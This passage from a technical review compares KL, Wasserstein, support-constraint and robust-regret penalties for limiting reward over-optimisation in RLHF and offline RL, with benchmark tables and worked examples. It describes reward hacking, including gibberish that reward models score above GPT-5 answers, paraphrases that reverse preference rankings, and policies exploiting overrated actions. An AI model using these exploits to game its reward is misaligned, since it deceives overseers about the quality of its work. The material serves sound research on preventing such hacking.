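| Jensen–Shannon | 0.204 | 0.424 | 4.20 |
| Total variation | 0.052 | 0.376 | 4.07 |
| χ² | 0.540 | 0.344 | 4.14 |
| WPR | 0.608 | 0.616 | 4.27 |

WPR is the only penalty here that clearly beats KL on both tasks. With 250 comparisons, the standard error of each win rate is about 0.03, so chance in the judging is unlikely to explain this. But the five repeats used new prompts and replies with the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the results vary between training runs. On MT-Bench every alternative beats KL, and WPR's lead over the best of the others is tiny.

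WPR's advantage looks smaller elsewhere. Its win rate over KL was 0.532 with Gemma-7B on summaries, which is hard to tell from a tie, and 0.560 with a small Qwen model on dialogue. For code, Na and colleagues trained CodeGemma-7B with a reward based on unit tests. With WPR, the model solved 8.79% of 5,000 test problems on the first attempt, about 24 more problems than with KL (8.32%). It solved 7.84% before reinforcement learning.

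The gains seem not to depend much on the exact formula for the ground cost, since replacing straight-line distance with cosine distance gave a win rate of 0.644 on summaries. Using embeddings from the larger Gemma model lowered the win rate from 0.608 to 0.556, even though one might expect them to capture meaning better. Cutting the Sinkhorn passes from 10 to 5 lowered it to 0.328. Na and colleagues attribute that drop to poor convergence, but a weaker penalty could also explain it. If many tokens follow the isolated-token formula, halving the passes would more than halve the penalty's strength.

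They also found WPR more lenient than KL. With each penalty multiplied by its best weight, the WPR penalty rose by 0.58 on average for each unit of KL penalty. Different weights would change that slope, so leniency isn't a fixed property of the distance. The correlation of 0.917 between the penalties may matter more here, because departures that were large under one were mostly large under the other. These runs therefore probably contained few of the cases where a Wasserstein penalty and KL differ most.

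### What a win rate misses

A win rate measures which of two typical replies a judge prefers, so it detects rare exploits poorly. If 1% of replies contain an exploit, there is an 8% chance that none of the 250 samples contains one. Even if the judge caught every exploit, the win rate would fall by only about one point.

Judges can also miss common exploits if they have the same weaknesses as the reward model. They can also confidently prefer one of two answers that mean the same thing, as *S-SPPO* reports for the automatic judge in one popular training method.

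A summary can win a comparison and still be wrong about the main event, as in one of the samples that Na and colleagues print. In the original post, a driver stops just past a gate so that it comes down in front of the tailgater behind him. In the WPR model's summary, the gate goes *up* and blocks him out. GPT-4 still preferred that summary, reasonably, because the KL model's summary invented a minor collision.

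The paper does not compare the proxy reward with true quality as optimisation gets stronger, even in its appendices. The closest result is a dialogue experiment that varied the penalty weight β, in which WPR beat the model from before reinforcement learning over a wide range of values. This is encouraging, but each run lasted only one pass through the data, and a policy can beat its starting model even if its proxy reward rises much faster than its quality.

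A direct test would be to train for much longer at several values of β and plot the reward model's score against the judgement of people or a much stronger model. The code that Na and colleagues released already saves the reward model's score with every reply, so those scores would be easy to collect.

### How smooth are language reward models?

Editing a reply without changing its quality is a good way to test the smoothness that the Wasserstein error bound relies on, because any change in the score is then a change in the error.

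In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the inputs of ten leading reward models, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation. They made the same kind of edit to the better and the worse reply and checked whether the model still ranked them correctly. In the maths problems, right answers had always appeared in a box and wrong ones under a heading. Swapping these formats could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some other edits barely affected the ranking but changed the scores a lot, which matters here because the bound concerns scores.

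Deliberately searching for edits that mislead a particular model does more damage than *Robustness* tests like these, which use the same edits for every model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) took pairs of replies that a reward model ranked correctly, found the words to which its scores were most sensitive, and had GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning, for up to 15 rounds. This reversed 41.0% and 37.8% of the correct rankings in two top reward models on dialogue data, and 63.1% and 64.1% on questions that test truthfulness. When a gap of m between two scores reverses, at least one score has moved by more than m/2. Some of the rewrites may have changed the quality of the replies slightly, but hardly enough to explain this many reversals.

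Reward models show some smoothness at the level of single tokens. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. One small model gave "LOVE" 4.56, "love" 4.34 and "Love" 4.28, while its worst tokens scored below −9. But the reward models were more sensitive to differences among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones, and training pushes a policy towards high scores. Reward models with similar training also disagreed strongly, so a slope measured on one may not hold for another.

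These numbers show that small edits can cause errors large enough to change which reply wins. They aren't Lipschitz constants, because they aren't divided by the ground cost of the edits.

Training can reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues penalised a reward model for scoring a reply and its paraphrase differently, and its average loss of accuracy across all the edits fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points on chat and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tests another training method on the same benchmark, using reward models built from Gemma and Qwen.

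Reward models can also make large errors on text far from normal language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found meaningless text that a leading reward model scored at 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5. Random tokens scored −3.4, so text doesn't score highly just because it is strange.

Would either penalty outweigh a gap of 26 points? Take a reply of 256 tokens, the longest that WPR's experiments allowed, in which every token has a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ and lies 3.6 away from what the reference would write. Leaving out the entropy term and the truncations, the total penalties at the weights that Na and colleagues chose are:

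| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 27 | 5.3 |
| WPR | 46 | 0.46 |

The comparison is rough, since reward models use different scales. On summaries, both penalties are about as large as the gap or larger. On dialogue, both are much smaller than the gap, and WPR's penalty is less than a tenth of KL's. WPR's penalty can't grow much further because embedding distances have a maximum, while the KL penalty keeps rising as the reference probability falls. At the dialogue weights, such gibberish is kept out mostly because a policy sampling from its own 50 most likely tokens is unlikely to produce it.

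## Can training allow new outputs and still block exploits?

Adjusting the penalty weight can't separate useful new outputs from exploits. Doing that requires other information, such as which outputs the data contain, where the reward model is accurate, or how wrong its scores could be.

### Keeping the support but not the probabilities

Like the KL penalty, ReFORM prevents the policy from producing outputs outside the reference policy's support, but it lets the policy freely change the probabilities of outputs within it. In the three-output example, the best policy under a support constraint alone always produces B, for an average reward of 2. The KL optimum at β = 1 averages 1.54 and also never produces C.

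Zhang and colleagues build the constraint into the policy itself, which leaves no penalty weight to tune. ReFORM joins two flow models:

1. An imitation policy learns to turn random noise into the dataset's actions. Its noise is uniform over a ball, whereas most flow policies use normally distributed noise.
2. A noise generator learns which noise to feed the imitation policy so that the critic rates the resulting action highly. The critic has no influence on the imitation policy.

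The noise generator starts from a random point in the ball and moves it in ten small steps. If a step would leave the ball, ReFORM removes the part of the step that points outward. The final noise is therefore always in the ball, so the imitation policy could have produced every action.

This works only because the noise is bounded. With normally distributed noise, the support would exclude nothing, as with the image generators. When Zhang and colleagues used such noise for both models on a single-cube task, the robot learned nothing.

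The imitation policy's support can also be larger than the data's. A continuous flow maps the ball of noise to one connected region of actions. In the earlier car example, the imitation policy must therefore drive straight ahead for some noise, even if the data contain only steering left and right. Good imitation training makes that noise rare, but ReFORM doesn't penalize rare actions. If the critic overrates driving straight, the noise generator can produce that noise every time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ReFORM inherits the imitation policy's errors.

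ReFORM was tested on 40 OGBench tasks, half with data from an expert policy and half with data from a noisy, very poor one. It was compared with methods including FQL, which uses a Wasserstein penalty and was run at its tuned weight, a tenth of that weight and ten times it. ReFORM had the best overall scores on both kinds of data with the same settings throughout. FQL did best with the tuned weight on expert data, but a tenth of that weight worked better on noisy data. On a small test problem with two-dimensional actions, FQL produced actions outside the support, while ReFORM reached the two best regions inside it.

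Penalising distance from the reference helps when the reference is good. With expert data, ReFORM, which has no such penalty, learns more slowly than methods that have one.

### Exploits inside the support

A support constraint does not stop the policy from choosing actions within the support that the critic overrates. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated agent that has to go around a wall. Under a support constraint alone, the policy became almost deterministic and settled on a false peak in the critic's estimates, and the agent got stuck at the wall.

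LASER keeps ReFORM's bounded noise and adds an entropy bonus with weight α, which rewards the noise generator for spreading its choices over the ball. Write Q(a) for the critic's estimate of action a. As in the entropic Wasserstein problem, the bonus acts as a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, so the best noise distribution is proportional to exp(Q/α). The imitation policy turns uniform noise into its own actions, so the best policy over actions is

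π*(a) proportional to π_imitation(a) · exp(Q(a)/α)

This is again the KL optimum, with the imitation policy as the reference and α as the penalty weight. In its ideal form, LASER is therefore a KL penalty with a reference whose support is bounded, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an alternative to penalising KL from the behaviour policy. The equivalence no longer holds if the imitation policy learns from non-uniform noise while the entropy bonus stays the same. They tried this on one task and got a similar success rate.

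The LASER experiments used the same 40 tasks and included QAM, which trains a flow policy under a KL penalty. These are average success rates in percent, calculated from the results for each task:

| Method | What restrains it | Cubes (20 tasks) | Maze, expert data (5) | Maze, noisy data (5) | Scenes (10) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQL | Bound on squared W2 | 62 | 57 | 95 | 53 | 63 |
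| QAM | KL penalty | 81 | 86 | 0 | 54 | 65 |
| ReFORM | Support constraint | 72 | 79 | 91 | 57 | 72 |
| LASER | Support constraint and entropy | 86 | 90 | 93 | 71 | 83 |

On the cube tasks, LASER without the entropy bonus averaged 58%, slightly below FQL. So banning new actions was no better than a Wasserstein penalty when nothing restrained the policy inside the support.

ReFORM has no entropy bonus either, but its correction happens to keep the noise varied. When a step points straight out of the ball, the correction cancels it completely and the noise stays where it was. On tasks with two cubes, between 97% and 99% of steps would have left the ball without the correction.

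FQL, which uses a Wasserstein penalty, and QAM, which uses a KL penalty, can be compared unusually closely because they used the same number of critics and the same network sizes, and both had their penalty weights tuned for each environment and dataset. QAM did much better on the cubes, while FQL did much better on the mazes with noisy data, where QAM never succeeded. The KL penalty may not have caused that failure, because LASER's ideal policy is also a KL optimum and LASER scored 93% there. The penalty also isn't the only difference between FQL and QAM, since FQL's policy produces an action in one step and QAM's takes ten.

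ReFORM and LASER both exclude every action outside the imitation policy's support. They therefore miss the gains that Mao and colleagues found from actions just beyond the data, unless the imitation policy covers those actions.

### Staying where the reward model has data

A softmax language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so its support contains every text and the constraint needs a different boundary. The reference policy may not be the best basis for that boundary, which should depend on where the proxy reward is accurate. A reward model may have learned from good replies that the reference policy would almost never write.

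Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, draw the boundary around the reward model's training data. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token output with a score. Dai and colleagues keep both outputs, so that the same network scores a reply and estimates how likely each token would be in the reward data. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), then works as follows:

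1. A token counts as *supported* if its estimated probability in the reward data is above a tiny threshold. In the theory the threshold is zero, but the estimate is never exactly zero.
2. A single unsupported token makes the whole reply unsupported.
3. During training, a value network estimates the future reward of each partial reply. After an unsupported token, BSPO sets this network's target to a fixed minimum, whatever score the reward model would give. After a supported token, the target follows the usual rule.

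A high score therefore can't compensate for an unsupported token. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, training converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. If a policy already uses only supported tokens, BSPO leaves the values of those tokens unchanged. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages good replies that the reference policy rarely produces, even when the reward model can score them accurately.

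To test whether unsupported replies are a problem, one experiment used a reward model with eight billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller proxies on its judgements. Each pair they judged contained a reply written during training and the starting model's reply to the same prompt. The proxy and the larger model preferred the same reply in 75.91% of pairs when the new reply was supported, but in only 58.10% when it was unsupported, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of unsupported replies grew as training went on.

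Unfamiliar tokens may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported replies were more common late in training, when the policy had spent longer learning to raise the proxy's score. Late replies might get inaccurate proxy scores more often even if every token were familiar. Comparing supported and unsupported replies from the same point in training would help separate the two explanations.

With proxy reward models of three sizes, BSPO kept raising the true reward throughout training, while most of the alternatives eventually lowered it. The alternatives included a KL penalty and methods that combine several reward models. BSPO avoided this decline at larger KL divergences from the starting model than the KL penalty did. Dai and colleagues did not include a Wasserstein penalty in this comparison.

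BSPO should stop exploits made of strange tokens, like the gibberish that scored above GPT-5's answers. It doesn't stop exploits written in ordinary words, and the proxy disagreed with the true reward on about 24% of pairs even when the replies were supported. A reply can also be strange as a whole without containing an unsupported token. If the threshold were 0.0001, a reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability just above the threshold, would count as supported, although the whole reply's probability in the reward data would be about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

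BSPO loses any good reply that needs a token that never appears in that context in the reward data. Dai and colleagues note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported reply at all. But BSPO can allow outputs outside the reference policy's usual range, as long as the reward data contain similar outputs.

A Wasserstein penalty could use the same boundary. In the entropic version, the best policy has the same support as the base measure ν. If ν were the distribution of the reward data, the policy could produce outputs that the reference never does, but only ones that the reward data cover. In the three-output example, the policy could then produce C only if people had rated outputs like C. The reward model could learn from those ratings that C is bad, though its score for C might still be wrong.

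### Combining reweighting with transport

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2022), in *(f, Γ)-Divergences*, define a family of measures that let a policy both reweight the reference's outputs and move them. One member combines KL with W1:

D(π, π_ref) = minimum over η of [ KL(η || π_ref) + L · W1(π, η) ]

Here η is an intermediate distribution. Reweighting the reference into η incurs a KL penalty, and then moving η's probability to form the trained policy incurs a penalty of L per unit of distance.

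An output outside the support has a finite penalty under this measure. Setting η to the reference skips the reweighting and leaves L times W1. Setting η to the trained policy skips the transport and leaves the ordinary KL divergence. Since D is the minimum over all choices of η, it is never larger than either. For a policy that always produces one output x, it equals −log E_ref[exp(−L · c(x, y))]. These are the values for the reference with half its probability at 0 and half at 1, with L = 1:

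| Trained policy | KL | W1 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Always 1.1 | infinite | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Always 10 | infinite | 9.5 | 9.38 |

This way of combining the penalties is more lenient than using either KL or L times W1 alone. Adding KL to W1 would be stricter, but the sum is infinite outside the reference policy's support, so it would ban new outputs again.

The combination also gives some exploits a small penalty. Suppose the reference produces an odd output one time in a thousand, 100 units from everything else it produces, and an exploit lies 0.1 units beyond the odd output. A policy that always produces the exploit has an infinite KL from the reference and a W1 distance of about 100. Under the combined measure with L = 1, its penalty is only about 7. Always producing the odd output contributes 6.9 nats, and moving from there to the exploit adds 0.1.

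To find the best policy, let v(y) be the most that output y can earn by staying or moving:

v(y) = the maximum over x of r(x) − β · L · c(x, y)

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(v(y)/β), rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and then moves each output's probability to its best destination. In the three-output example with β = L = 1, v is 3 for A, which moves to C, and 2 for B, which stays where it is. Reweighting therefore shifts probability from B to A before A's share moves to C, so the policy produces C with probability 0.86, up from 0.7 under the plain Wasserstein penalty. If C is the exploit with a true reward of −10, the average true reward falls from −6.4 to −8.4.

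A large L gives a better result. Once βL exceeds the proxy's steepest slope, which is 2 in this example, no move is worthwhile and the best policy is exactly the KL optimum. A W1 penalty with such a high weight would keep the policy at the reference. The combined measure can prevent moves to new outputs while still letting the policy favour better existing ones. With a slightly smaller L, the only worthwhile moves are those where the proxy's score rises most steeply, including moves to the sharp peaks that Ackermann and colleagues associate with reward hacking.

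The combined measure also limits the average error, if the error satisfies the conditions for both earlier limits. Apply the KL limit to η, then add the most that the error can rise as η's probability moves. If t · Lip(e) is at most L, the result is

average e under π ≤ ( D(π, π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(t·e)] ) / t

This is the KL limit with D in place of KL. It holds only if the reward error has light tails under the reference policy and a bounded slope everywhere, including where nobody has checked it.

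Birrell and colleagues tested their measures as losses for training image generators and compared them with a Wasserstein loss. Restraining a policy under a flawed reward is a different problem, so these tests provide no evidence about which exploits the measures would fail to block.

### Treating the reward as uncertain

Wasserstein distance can also describe uncertainty about the reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider every distribution over reward functions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward model. This set is called a *Wasserstein ball*. In the version that the training algorithm uses, the true average scores of the possible replies to a single prompt may differ from their learned scores, as long as the absolute differences add up to at most δ across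 all replies.

The ground cost of this Wasserstein ball measures the difference between scores, not the distance between replies. The ball is not a penalty on the policy, its definition doesn't include the reference policy, and every policy remains available.

The method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret*. For a given list of scores, regret is the gap between the average score of the best possible policy and that of the chosen one. Standard robust optimisation would maximise the worst-case score itself, which Wang and colleagues consider too pessimistic. They prove that the worst-case regret is

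δ + max over i of [ r_i − δ · π_i ] − (average r under π)

where r_i is reply i's learned score and π_i its probability. In the worst case, the whole error budget goes into raising the true score of one reply that already scores high but has little probability. The policy protects itself by spreading probability over several high-scoring replies.

If δ is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best scores, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. As δ grows, the policy adds lower-scoring replies one at a time, and in the limit all replies become equally likely.

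In the three-output example, the policy always produces C when δ is at most 3. If C's true reward is −10, its score is wrong by 15, so δ must be at least 15 for the ball to contain the true rewards. At δ = 15 the policy produces A with probability 0.22, B with 0.29 and C with 0.49, for an average true reward of about −4.1, compared with 1.3 for the reference. Raising δ further never brings C's probability below a third. The method therefore makes an exploit less common when other outputs score nearly as high, but doesn't block it.

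A language model that made every possible reply equally likely would write gibberish. The practical algorithm avoids this by using only replies sampled from the current policy. It builds on GRPO, a standard method that samples several replies to each prompt and compares their scores, and adds a bonus to replies that score well but have a low probability compared with others in the group. It has no KL penalty, but it uses KL to set δ, the assumed error, which increases as the policy moves further from the reference.

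Wang and colleagues measured true reward with a separate reward model. Their method peaked at 1.43 during training, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO (another standard training method) and 0.79 for standard robust optimisation. None of these alternatives has a Wasserstein penalty on the policy. Developers would also need to stop training at the peak to get these results, which is difficult without access to the true reward.

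Minimizing worst-case regret doesn't guarantee that training improves on the reference policy, because regret compares the trained policy with the best policy for each possible reward, not with the reference. Here, at δ = 15, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is worse than the reference.
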